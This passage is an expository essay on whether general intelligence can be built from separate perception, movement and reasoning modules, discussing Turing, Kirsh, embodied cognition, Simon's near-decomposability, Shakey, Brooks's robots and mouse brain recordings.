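# Can General Intelligence Be Built from Separate Parts? Perception, Movement and Reasoning

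## What the objection claims and what would test it

Every familiar intelligent creature perceives, moves and reasons with one nervous system. Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly studied these abilities separately. One group writes programs that recognise objects, another writes controllers for arms and wheels, and a third works on planning, mathematics or language. All of them expect that someone can join the results later. Critics hold that the low-level functions (perception and the control of movement) are so closely tied to reasoning that building them separately loses some of the ability, and that a general intelligence assembled from separate parts will therefore fall short. General intelligence means, roughly, the capacity to learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether physical skill belongs in that range, and the answer matters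 a good deal when assessing the objection.

The English mathematician Alan Turing faced the choice before AI had a name. In an internal report of 1948, *Intelligent Machinery*, he considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, cameras and microphones and wheels included, and letting the result wander the countryside to learn. He thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, and much too slow. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and to set it to games, cryptography and mathematics. (Learning languages was also on his list, but he worried that it leaned too heavily on the senses and on getting about.)

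Turing (1950) returned to this question at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the essay that introduced the Turing test. He suggested starting with a very abstract activity, such as chess, or giving the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted people to try both. Even the second gives the machine senses but no limbs. Turing was not worried about missing legs and eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown him that teaching is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

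By 1990 much of the field had settled on the abstract option and no longer noticed that it was a choice. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, identified five assumptions that divided the research programmes of the day. One of them, disembodiment, is the assumption that cognition and the knowledge it draws on "can be studied largely in abstraction from the details of perception and motor control". In practice, a researcher gives the program a symbolic description of its surroundings, and the program outputs a symbolic description of an action. Connecting each symbol to the thing it is about, which is called grounding, is left to someone else as a separate job.

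Kirsh presented the case for this assumption before criticizing it. Anyone who knows that the pen is on the desk and that the pen is black can infer that a black pen is on the desk, however their eyes work. Knowledge from one field can also be useful in another, as when a fact learned in astronomy helps in making calendars. And two creatures with different bodies may learn the same subject in the same way, which an observer would miss by describing only what their limbs do. So some of intelligence can be studied apart from perception and movement, and the dispute is over how much.

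### Three premises

Laid out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. In animals, perception and movement are entangled with reasoning.
2. The entanglement does useful work, so cutting it makes reasoning worse.
3. Any general intelligence must get that work done in the same way.

Therefore a general intelligence assembled from separately built parts will fall short.

Evidence against premise 1 would include cases of people who lose a sense or the use of their limbs and still reason as well as before, or brain recordings that show thinking without any contribution from the regions that handle sight and movement.

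Premise 2 needs a different sort of evidence. If the brain's movement regions become active whenever someone reads about running, that supports premise 1, but the activity might be a by-product that contributes nothing to the reasoning. To find out, an experimenter has to disturb those regions or prevent the movement, and see whether the reasoning suffers. If it does not, that is evidence against premise 2.

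The timing of the interference matters too. If an adult goes blind and still reasons as well as before, she doesn't need sight for reasoning now, but she may have needed it at the age of two. A dependence is developmental if one ability is needed to acquire another but not to use it afterwards. It is constitutive if the first ability is part of the second, so that removing the first at any time damages the second. If the dependence is only developmental, a builder might only need to copy the finished adult, or to supply the missing experience in some other form.

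Premise 3 covers every possible general intelligence, so one machine that reasons well across a wide range of tasks, but does so some other way, would refute it. No number of experiments on animals could establish it. A more cautious critic would claim only that nobody will find another way with reasonable resources. Testing that claim means comparing how well a system built from separate parts and a single trained system perform, given similar effort and data.

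Premises 1 and 2 are discussed in the literature on embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world as well as on the brain. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. An ability such as understanding a sentence is weakly embodied if it is realised entirely in the brain, but partly by the kind of activity typical of sensing and moving. It is strongly embodied if it is realised partly outside the brain, in anatomy, posture, movement or even the gut. Their example of strong embodiment is gesture, because they hold that moving one's hands is part of how a thought forms.

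According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that defenders of the strong form wrongly move from "this is causally connected to thinking" to "this is part of thinking". A bowling ball's spin interacts with the surface of the lane, but nobody concludes that the spinning extends into the floor. Defenders reply that they only ever counted causal connections in which brain, body and world keep acting on each other.

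Newen and Gallagher illustrate the distinction with a car, which needs a motor to be a car at all but needs fuel only to run. On the strict reading they give, a constitutive part is one without which the ability could not exist in any possible situation. If perception were part of reasoning in that sense, premise 3 would follow. But it is hard to see how an experiment on human beings could show this. Such an experiment can show that people rely on their bodies when they think, but it leaves open whether some other thinker could think without a body, so premise 3 still needs its own evidence.

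A milder thesis in this literature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "conceptualization", is easy to mistake for the objection. According to this thesis, the body limits which concepts a creature can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. That may well be true, and it would give a bodiless machine odd concepts, but not necessarily worse ones.

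If general intelligence includes catching a ball and threading a needle, then a reasoning program with no senses or motor control is not generally intelligent, however good its mathematics. The argument's conclusion about a reasoner built on its own is then true by definition, so no measurement could count against it, and we would learn nothing about reasoning from it. Turing ruled out this kind of definition by stipulation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he declined to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

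One may think Turing's line between physical and intellectual abilities too convenient, since a surgeon's hands seem closer to her intelligence than her looks do. But even if the definition of intelligence includes physical skill, it requires only that the skill be present. A reasoner and a motor controller built separately and then wired together might meet that requirement.

### A body, or a single piece

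That last possibility shows that the objection tends to conflate the claim that a general intelligence needs a body with the claim that its parts cannot be built separately. Either claim could be true without the other, and there are examples of all four combinations.

| | Separate modules | One integrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body | Shakey, a wheeled robot of the late 1960s with distinct programs for vision, planning and movement | An animal |
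| Has no body | A set of expert systems, each applying hand-written rules to one narrow field | A single language model, one network trained on text |

The top row should do better than the bottom row if having a body matters, and the right-hand column should do better than the left if integration matters. An animal differs from a set of expert systems in both respects, so its better performance doesn't establish either claim. A capable language model is evidence against the need for a body, but it isn't evidence that modules are enough, because it isn't built from modules. Shakey's clumsiness isn't evidence that a body is needed, because Shakey had one.

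(Putting animals in the right-hand column grants premise 1 for the sake of the table. Somebody who thinks the brain is full of modules would move them to the left.)

The weak and strong forms of embodied cognition correspond fairly well to the table. In the weak form, thought shares brain machinery with sensing and moving. If that is true, it is a reason to doubt that the parts can be separated, but a network without a body might share machinery internally as a brain does. Only the strong form, if true of every thinker, would make the body itself indispensable.

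Kirsh's best example, picking things up, at first seems to support both claims. Roboticists traditionally framed the problem as finding a sequence of joint movements that takes the hand from a given starting position to a stable grip on a given object. People once thought a machine had to compute the object's three-dimensional shape, then the final position of every joint, then the path between start and finish. But a robot with a compliant hand, one that yields and moulds itself to what it touches, need only locate the object's rough centre of mass, send the palm there and close on contact. Most of that computation is therefore unnecessary, and a theorist who ignored the hand would attribute to the robot a great deal of knowledge it doesn't need.

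So bodies can do work that reasoning would otherwise have to do. But the compliant hand is also a very good module, because the planner sends it only one location and one instruction and the hand does the rest. The example therefore supports the claim about bodies and, if anything, counts against the claim that the parts can't be built separately.

Kirsh's more general argument has the same structure. He pointed out that whether a body of knowledge is adequate for a robot depends on the domain, what the robot can perceive, what it can do and what its goals are. If any of these changes, different distinctions become worth drawing. A chemist writing down facts about liquids for a robot will tend to describe them by properties that she can recognise by eye but the robot perhaps cannot. Whoever designs the reasoner therefore needs to know about the body, but two teams can meet that need by sharing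 a specification.

Kirsh accepted the argument against disembodiment as sound but asked how far it applies. He expected tasks to fall along a continuum. At one end are tasks like grasping, which nobody can state correctly without studying the body that performs them. At the other are word problems, number problems and puzzles, where the solver's type of body hardly matters. He left the question of where most of intelligence lies on this continuum to experiment, which still seems right.

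### What counts as a module

A module is a part of a system that engineers can build, train or study separately because it exchanges only limited information with the rest. Its interface is the form its output takes, such as a list of detected objects. A pipeline is a chain of modules in which each works on the output of the one before.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word a narrower sense in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are mental systems that work fast, run automatically and cannot use most of what the rest of the mind knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two lines of equal length look unequal when arrowheads point outwards on one and inwards on the other, and they still look unequal after one has measured them, because the visual system has no access to that knowledge. Fodor counted perception and the decoding of language as modular, but not reasoning.

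An engineering module need not satisfy Fodor's description. A planner that one team built in isolation may be slow, run only on request and consult every fact in the database. Training a network as one piece, meanwhile, might well produce a region inside it that is fast, automatic and closed. Fodor's sense of "module" does raise a problem for premise 1. If he was right about vision, evolution put a boundary between perception and belief that lets perception's results out but lets little back in.

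*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a general argument for expecting such boundaries, using a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora's watches are just as complex, but he builds them from stable subassemblies. He joins ten parts into a unit, ten units into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when a call interrupts him, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

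Simon supposed a chance of p = 0.01 that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus then completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora completes an assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Hora has to finish 111 assemblies per watch, but he loses only about five parts per interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon concluded from these figures that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

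The arithmetic is wrong, as it happens. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT engineering course, gives a corrected version. Each addition takes on average T = 1/(1 − p) tries, and before every try the earlier parts have to be in place, so the expected number of steps to assemble k parts is S(k) = T + T·S(k − 1), starting from S(0) = 0. This sums to

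S(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p.

Tempus, with k = 1,000, needs about 2,316,000 steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each of 111 assemblies, or about 1,174 in total. The true ratio is therefore 1,973, about half of Simon's figure, but Tempus is still far slower.

But the parable is about how long a watch takes to make. Simon stipulated that both men's watches were very fine, whereas the objection is about whether a thing made from subassemblies is as good as a thing made whole. Saltzer's notes, unlike Simon's essay, list reasons against hierarchy. A hierarchical design may need more components or rule out a function that somebody needed, and the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

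Simon's other idea transfers better to minds. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. For example, a well-insulated building might have thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles, with every cubicle starting at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature has evened out within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe the building's long-run behavior.

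The disagreement about modules is therefore about how closely perception and reasoning interact, which one could in principle measure. Defenders of modules think the two interact so weakly that each needs only a brief summary from the other. The critics think they interact as closely as the parts within a single module. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but added that they are common in nature. His case thus creates a presumption in favour of modules, which can fail for any particular pair of functions.

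### What a split can cost

The engineering version of the objection doesn't depend on any claim about animals. An engineer who thought premise 1 was false could still expect separately built parts to perform worse than a system built as a whole, for any of four reasons.

The first is that an interface throws information away. Let X be the scene in front of a robot, Y the camera image, and Z a list of objects computed from the image alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Whenever Z depends on X only by way of Y, a situation written X → Y → Z, the data-processing inequality holds:

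I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses two ways of splitting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The second term on the left is zero because Z is independent of X once Y is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. I(X;Z) therefore cannot exceed I(X;Y), so processing Y cannot restore information about X that an earlier step discarded.

Losing information matters only if the task needs it. Suppose a cup is either full or empty and its handle is on either the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely. A clear image carries both bits of information, while an object list with the entry "cup, full" or "cup, empty" carries only one. The list is as good as the image for a planner deciding whether to fetch the coffee pot, but a planner that has to reach for the handle can do no better than chance at picking the correct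 side.

The inequality also applies inside a single network, where each layer processes the output of the last and discards a lot of information. But end-to-end training adjusts the whole system for its final task, so the task determines what is kept, whereas in a pipeline a designer decides this beforehand by choosing the interface. The designer may choose well for a narrow machine, but a general machine's tasks are open-ended, and nobody can write down in advance everything they will require. Fixing the interface in advance is therefore the most serious of the four drawbacks for building general intelligence from separate parts. Widening the interface to send the image along with the list works, but the planner then has to do some of the visual processing.

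Errors also accumulate. If five stages each get 95% of cases right, independently, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result, the chain succeeds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. With ten stages, the rate falls to 60%. But independence is a strong assumption. The five-stage rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no two stages fail on the same case, to 95%, if they all fail on the same cases. A later stage that can detect implausible input will also correct some errors, so the 77% illustrates the risk better than it predicts the actual success rate.

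Another problem is that a part can do what it was trained to do and still make the whole system fail. For example, a kitchen robot might use either of two object detectors. One names 97% of objects correctly but is very poor at recognising clear glass, while the other names 94% correctly and recognises glass well. A team that scores detectors by the share of objects they name correctly will choose the first, and the robot will break glasses. End-to-end training would have penalised the breakages directly. A better score would have done so too, but only if the team had thought of it in time.

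Finally, a plain pipeline runs in one direction, so earlier stages get nothing back from later ones. Human perception does not seem to work like that. Kirsh described it as a way of gathering evidence, in which people's eyes jump about a scene as they look for clues to what a thing is and, shortly afterwards, for confirmation of their guess. In this account, reasoning steers perception from moment to moment, so it is also hard to treat the two as Simon's separate rooms, which should above all be independent in the short run. A program that receives one finished list of objects can't take a second look at a doubtful one. Letting it request a new image also helps with the first problem, because the image brings in information that the list lacked, and the chain X → Y → Z no longer describes the system.

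An engineer can add such a return channel and keep the modules. The more traffic the channel carries, the closer the two parts come to being one, with no clear cutoff. Simon's definition is vague in the same way, because he let the theorist choose how small the interactions between subsystems must be.

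## Shakey and Brooks's insect-like robots

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a robot intended to combine the separate branches of AI. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels. It had a television camera and a range-finder on top, touch sensors like a cat's whiskers around its edge, and a radio link to the large computer that ran its programs. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them.

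*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the ground rules the team adopted at the start. One was to do no extensive research on vision, because existing methods seemed good enough and work on machine perception "could and should continue independently". So even a project built around a robot adopted the assumption that Kirsh later called disembodiment. But the team found very little vision technology to borrow and had to start its own vision project, as Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recount in *Shakey*.

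### An errand for Shakey

Suppose Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, the door between the rooms is open, and a user types in the goal of having the box in room 1.

The robot needs a description of its surroundings before it can plan. A few special vision routines find objects in the camera image and work out where they are. They also use the dark skirting board to correct the robot's estimate of its own position, which drifts as the wheels turn. The results go into a shared model of the world, written as statements in formal logic. For this errand the important ones would be roughly:

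- inroom(robot, r1)
- inroom(box, r2)
- joinsrooms(d1, r1, r2)
- doorstatus(d1, open)

The planner, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), works only on these statements, not on the image. Each of its operators describes something the robot can do by listing what must be true beforehand, what becomes true afterwards and what stops being true. STRIPS looks for a difference between the goal and the model, and then for an operator that would remove it. Here inroom(box, r1) is missing, and pushing the box through the door would add it. But the robot must be in the same room as the box to push it, so getting the robot into room 2 becomes a subgoal. The operator for going through a door achieves this, and its conditions already hold. The plan is therefore to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

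*STRIPS* (1971), the paper in which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson presented the planner, distinguishes an operator from its action routine. Applying the operator changes only the model, while running the routine moves the robot.

Another program, PLANEX, then carries out the plan by calling one routine after another. Each routine is a table of conditions and actions. In slightly simplified form, the one for going through a door reads:

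| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| In front of the door, and the door is open | Go through |
| Near the door, and the door is open | Line up with it |
| Near the door, and nobody knows whether it is open | Take a picture of it |
| The door is closed | Stop and report failure |
| None of the above | Drive to a point near the door |

The program checks its conditions in order, performs the action paired with the first one that holds, and then starts again at the top. If the wheels slip while the robot is lining up, it lines up again.

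PLANEX also checked the plan as a whole. According to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of teaching notes, it kept track of the current state of the world and compared this with what each coming step required. If the box had slid out of reach, PLANEX could make a new plan from there, reusing the parts of the old one that still worked. If the robot was closer to its goal than expected, PLANEX could take advantage of that. Kuipers and colleagues call this error recovery critically important, because a robot has to deal with plans that go wrong, unlike a planner that only prints them out.

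Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote *Shakey*, remembers the robot slowly and laboriously computing models of its environment and making its way across one large room. He estimates that it probably travelled less than a kilometre over the whole project. The robot was slow partly because computing power was limited. The largest computer that DEC could have sold SRI in 1966 did 250,000 additions per second and had about 150 kilobytes of memory.

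Even at that speed, Shakey needed specially prepared rooms. The team set up about half a dozen, furnished with large blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. They had first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. According to Nilsson's report, the floor tiles had no detectable markings, the objects had no patterns or shiny surfaces, and evenly spaced ceiling lights and pale walls almost eliminated shadows. In the computer room, the brightest spot was only two and a half times as bright as the darkest.

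This matters for the objection because an interface between perception and reasoning loses information only if the room contains something it can't represent. Shakey's statements about boxes, doors and positions were adequate because the room contained little else. The team had, in effect, made the room fit the interface. They acknowledged that their first step towards a general visual capability was "very small indeed".

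The split also had advantages. The team credited much of the system's effectiveness to clearly specifying its five levels, from the hardware up to PLANEX, and the connections between them. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) also remarked that tasks like Shakey's raise important conceptual problems and can require quite complex planning, although people commonly think they need little skill or intelligence.

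### Allen, layer by layer

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the opposite approach. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) described a family of robots that he and his students built without a planner or a central model of the world. The first, Allen, navigated by sonar and used the turning of its wheels to measure how far it had travelled. Its control program had three layers.

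The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a wall is one metre ahead and a chair is two metres to the left. The wall pushes the robot backwards with strength 1/1² = 1 and the chair pushes it to the right with strength 1/2² = 0.25. The sum points backwards and slightly to the right, and if it is strong enough, Allen moves that way. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is driving forward and something is right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried away.

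The second layer makes the robot, Allen, wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction and adds a force in that direction to the forces from the obstacles. If the new force is straight ahead with strength 1, it cancels the push from the wall, leaving only the push of 0.25 to the right. Allen then moves along the wall, away from the chair. The program has no representation of the chair, the wall or a route, though someone watching might well say that Allen had decided to go round the chair.

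The third layer makes Allen explore. This layer uses the sonar to look for distant places and sets a heading towards one of them, which overrides the wandering. The obstacle forces still push Allen off this heading, so the third layer measures how far Allen has gone and sends corrections.

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture, because each new layer takes over the ones below it while they continue to run. The layers consist of small machines connected by wires, each with a few possible states and some timers. A higher layer can tap into a lower layer's wire and replace the messages on it with its own. Each replacement lasts only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one then regains control without any instruction, which is one reason the robots coped well when something failed.

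A later robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from people's desks in offices. Its behaviour-producing modules did not communicate with one another inside the machine. Each took input from the sensors and sent its output to a network that selected which command reached the motors. A laser system recognised shapes like soda cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it sent no signal to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. As a result, if a person handed Herbert a can, it would take it and pull back its arm as usual, although nobody had programmed it to take cans from people.

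Herbert was more modular than Shakey, so Brooks's robots are not evidence against modules. Designers traditionally divide a system by function, into parts such as vision, planning and motor control, and hardly any of these produces behaviour until it is connected to the others. Brooks divided it by activity, into parts such as avoiding, wandering and grasping, each of which runs all the way from sensors to motors. He could build and debug one activity, leave it as it was, and add the next on top. The builders of the six-legged robot Genghis first made it stand up, then got it to cross rough ground and follow people by adding parts to its control network without changing the existing ones.

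In Simon's terms, Brooks claimed that the activities of an intelligent system are weakly connected to each other, but that perceiving and acting within each activity are strongly connected. If he is right, the objection is correct about separating perception from the rest of the system but wrong about building from separate parts in general.

### Why Brooks thought the usual cut was wrong

Brooks argued that the right description of a scene depends on the task, so no general-purpose vision system could give every user the same finished list of objects and relations. Designers of reasoning programs usually assume that vision will supply such a list, in the form of symbols the program can use. In a classic AI problem, a monkey has to work out how to reach some bananas, and the program is given a world of boxes, bananas and things being above other things. That description is useless for deciding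 whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks thought this made it a problem to fix the interface between vision and reasoning in advance, and that AI researchers hid the problem from themselves by typing in the descriptions by hand.

Brooks also argued that a detailed model of the world can't be kept current. In Kirsh's summary, he held that too many details of the real world might matter for any machine to update a model of them fast enough. Brooks thought a robot didn't need such a model, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, and a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. A retrospective on his 1991 paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as holding that the state of the world largely determines what such a robot does.

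Kirsh illustrates the point with an example from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. An animal running towards a tree could judge its distance and its speed, put both into a model and calculate when it will hit the tree. But there is a shortcut. A tree of width w at distance d fills an angle of about θ = w/d in the animal's eye. If the animal approaches at speed v, the angle grows at the rate θ′ = wv/d². Dividing one by the other gives

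θ/θ′ = d/v,

which is the time left before they collide. If the image grows by 2% in a tenth of a second, the animal has about 0.1/0.02 = 5 seconds. It never has to find out how wide the tree is, how far away it is or how fast it is approaching.

This shows only that some skills don't need a model. Even Brooks's laboratory built a robot with a map. The robot, Toto, followed walls and corridors, and whenever it came to a new landmark, a small piece of its program was assigned to that place and linked to the pieces for neighbouring places. To guide Toto to a destination, activity spread along these links from the destination back to the robot's current place. The map wasn't held in a central store, but it was still a model of places the robot could not currently sense. So the difficulty of keeping a model current is an argument against large, detailed, central models. A sparse map of things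 that rarely move is much easier to maintain.

### What evolution spent its time on

Brooks's best-known argument is based on how long evolution took. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, insects 450 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the hard part, which took evolution most of that time, is moving about and sensing the surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce. Once a creature can do that, he argued, language, problem solving and expert knowledge must be "rather simple".

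The roboticist Hans Moravec had already argued that mobility, sharp vision and the ability to survive in a changing environment are a necessary basis for true intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), he made the observation now known as Moravec's paradox, that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that this was because evolution has refined our senses and movements for so long that we no longer notice how difficult they are, while abstract thought is a recent trick that we haven't yet mastered.

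Brooks's figures don't quite support his claim about time. On his own dates, about 84% of the history of life had passed before the first fish, and most of that time went into cells and their chemistry, with little going into seeing or walking. A fairer count starts with the fish, and on that count human beings have existed for only the last half of one per cent of the time. The contrast is still striking, but it shows only how long each ability took to evolve. Evolution had no goal of producing reasoners, so the delay may reflect what was useful to animals more than what was difficult.

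A long evolution may show that a skill is hard, but not that reasoning needs it. The immune system is also old, intricate and present in every reasoner we know of, but nobody thinks a reasoning machine needs one. Animals have to eat and escape predators to leave descendants, so a reasoner without a body could never have evolved. We therefore can't learn from evolutionary history whether one would have worked.

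Brooks himself considered another explanation for the late burst of progress: symbols were the crucial invention, so AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than his own, because symbols developed without a careful connection to sensors and motors will not fit them. His comparison was fair evidence about mobile robots, but it didn't include machines that only answer questions or prove theorems, which have no motors for their symbols to fit.

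In his reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), Kirsh offered another explanation for why our higher skills took so little time to develop. People who have language can pass on what they learn, and culture spreads information much faster than genes do. These skills could therefore have developed quickly whether or not they rely heavily on the senses.

Moravec's paradox supports the objection even less than the evolutionary argument does. Computers played draughts at an adult level before they had the perceptual skill of a one-year-old. For draughts, at least, this is evidence that playing well does not require that skill. A critic can reply that draughts is a narrow game and that general reasoning is different. That may be true, but the critic would need other evidence to show it.

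Anyone who wants to build a robot should expect to spend more effort on its vision and movement than on its reasoning. Shakey's team, for example, ended up starting a vision project it had not planned.

### From the earwig to the tea tray

Kirsh had two replies to Brooks. His general reply was that tasks lie on a continuum. He granted that a compliant hand changes the problem of grasping, but expected the body to matter less and less towards the abstract end. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* discusses how much of human life lies at each end. Kirsh attributed to Brooks the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. By a concept he meant, roughly, the ability to pick out a property that several things share and to consider that other things might have it too. Someone with the concept of red can think of a red apple when looking at a green one.

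He thought a creature could do a great deal without concepts. Even jigsaw puzzles, he thought, are difficult mainly because of the perception they require, and take little reasoning. A good move in a jigsaw never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead, and an experienced player learns which corner or curve to look for. Brooks's kind of control works in situations like this, where a creature can choose a safe next action from what it currently perceives.

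Much of what people do depends on more than what they can sense at the moment. Kirsh's examples include predicting what someone else will do, taking precautions against a danger that is still out of sight, following a recipe and working out how much paper a parcel needs. When someone makes tea for guests, simple control systems can pour and stir. But somebody first has to count the guests, put out enough cups and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour, and sensing the teapot doesn't provide the information needed for any of these tasks. A robot would have to remember, calculate or ask, unless its designer had prepared it for that particular tea party.

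Another problem was transferring skills to new objects. A robot that finds soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny round surface has no obvious way to apply that skill to a coffee cup. Its designer can add a layer for cups and another for flyswatters, but only the designer notices that all these tasks involve grasping. Kirsh thought a creature needs more abstract descriptions to notice such similarities itself. He had similar doubts about how simple robots could handle competing motives. They can act on their strongest drive, but a person may turn down a bad breakfast for the sake of a good lunch, which requires weighing taste, diet and comfort against each other.

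Brooks defended his approach by arguing that reasoning takes too long in a changing world. Kirsh answered that people choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds whenever they speak, and that this choice must involve concepts of some kind. So thinking with concepts can be fast, though he admitted that nobody knew how people did it.

These objections are strong against the robots of 1990, but they are mostly of the form "it is hard to see how". Some of them had answers, since Toto could use its map to travel to places beyond the range of its sensors. Brooks could also fairly say that his programme was young, and he complained that nobody faults a medical expert system for failing to climb mountains. Still, his own list of unsolved problems began with how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, and a person has far more than that.

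Kirsh's case for concepts also doesn't require a separate reasoning module. He allowed that a system might think systematically about objects and properties without passing recognisable symbols around inside it, so a system with no separate parts could meet all his requirements.

### Cog and what came after

In 1993 Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid and began work at MIT on Cog, which had a head, a torso and arms but no legs. He and his colleagues reasoned that human intelligence depends on having a human kind of body and interacting with other people, so they wanted Cog to acquire skills somewhat as an infant does. (Brooks's 1997 paper *From Earwigs to Humans* apparently alludes to Kirsh's title.) By the early 2000s, when the project wound down, Cog could follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for objects it saw, turn a crank, play with a Slinky and imitate a nod. It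 did not learn to converse or plan, and it never approached the general abilities of a small child.

Cog's failure to get further is weak evidence against the idea behind it, because the learning methods and computers of the 1990s were poor, and disembodied programs of that decade didn't reach general intelligence either. But the project counts against the stronger hope in Brooks's evolutionary argument, that reasoning would be fairly simple once a robot could sense and move. Feigenbaum saw a similar case in 1993, when a large Japanese company asked him to evaluate its humanoid robot. It walked reliably and climbed stairs, but it had no goals and solved no problems.

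The insect approach did better commercially. Brooks co-founded iRobot in 1990, and in 2002 it launched the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner whose early models covered the floor using simple reflexes and no map. In 2015 iRobot added a model that mapped the house as it cleaned, because a robot with a map wastes less time going back over areas it has already covered.

Shakey's reasoning programs also outlived the robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) credit the project with providing the context and motivation for STRIPS and for A*, a method of finding the shortest path through a network. People now use A* to find routes in video games and on road maps, with no robot involved, which is a point in favour of building intelligence from modules. Having a robot helped the team discover which problems needed solving, which is a smaller point in favour of giving the system a body.

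The evidence of the period favoured Brooks's approach for getting around an ordinary office. Herbert ran on 24 slow processors and coped with cluttered desks, while Shakey needed a mainframe and painted blocks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shakey, because Herbert came more than a decade later and did one job, whereas a user could give Shakey a goal that nobody had programmed in advance. The planners were ahead at handling such new goals. Brooks noted that the two approaches looked complementary, since one allowed good reasoning in simple surroundings and the other allowed simple behaviour in complex ones, but he chose not to try combining them.

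In a common design of the 1990s, other roboticists put fast reactive control at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a layer in between that chose which behaviours to run. This resembles Kirsh's tea party, in which one system counts the cups and another pours. It also resembles Shakey, whose door routine already reacted to whatever situation it found, although the newer robots didn't need every object in the room to be painted first.

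## Signs of movement in perception and thought: brain recordings and reaction times

Brooks and Kirsh argued about robots, but the objection rests on the claim that perceiving, moving and reasoning are entangled in an animal's intact brain. Until recently this was hard to check, because experimenters seldom tracked the rest of an animal's body while recording its neurons, and they often attributed differences between trials to noise. In 2019 two teams filmed mice while recording from thousands of neurons, and found that the animals' fidgeting accounted for much of this variation.

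### Fidgeting mice

For *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. The neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope detected the glow. Each mouse could run on a ball floating on air while its head was held in place and an infrared camera filmed its face. The team computed how much each pixel of the film changed between frames and reduced these changes to a set of typical patterns that distinguish different kinds of facial movement. They then tried to predict the neurons' activity from these patterns.

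The usual score for such a prediction is the share of variance it explains,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the measured activity at each moment, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average activity. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The team scored predictions on stretches of recording that they had not used to fit the model, so a model could not do well by memorising.

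Sixteen patterns of facial movement explained 21% of the variance in neural activity in the mouse visual cortex. They explained 31% of the variance that one group of neurons shared with another, a measure that leaves out the random, unpredictable activity of single cells. Running speed, whisking and pupil size, which mostly track how alert a mouse is, explained only 11% of the total variance. So the visual cortex carried information about which movements a mouse was making, as well as how alert it was. In recordings from electrode probes across the brains of three mice, facial movement explained 21.9% of the variance on average, and 35.7% in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

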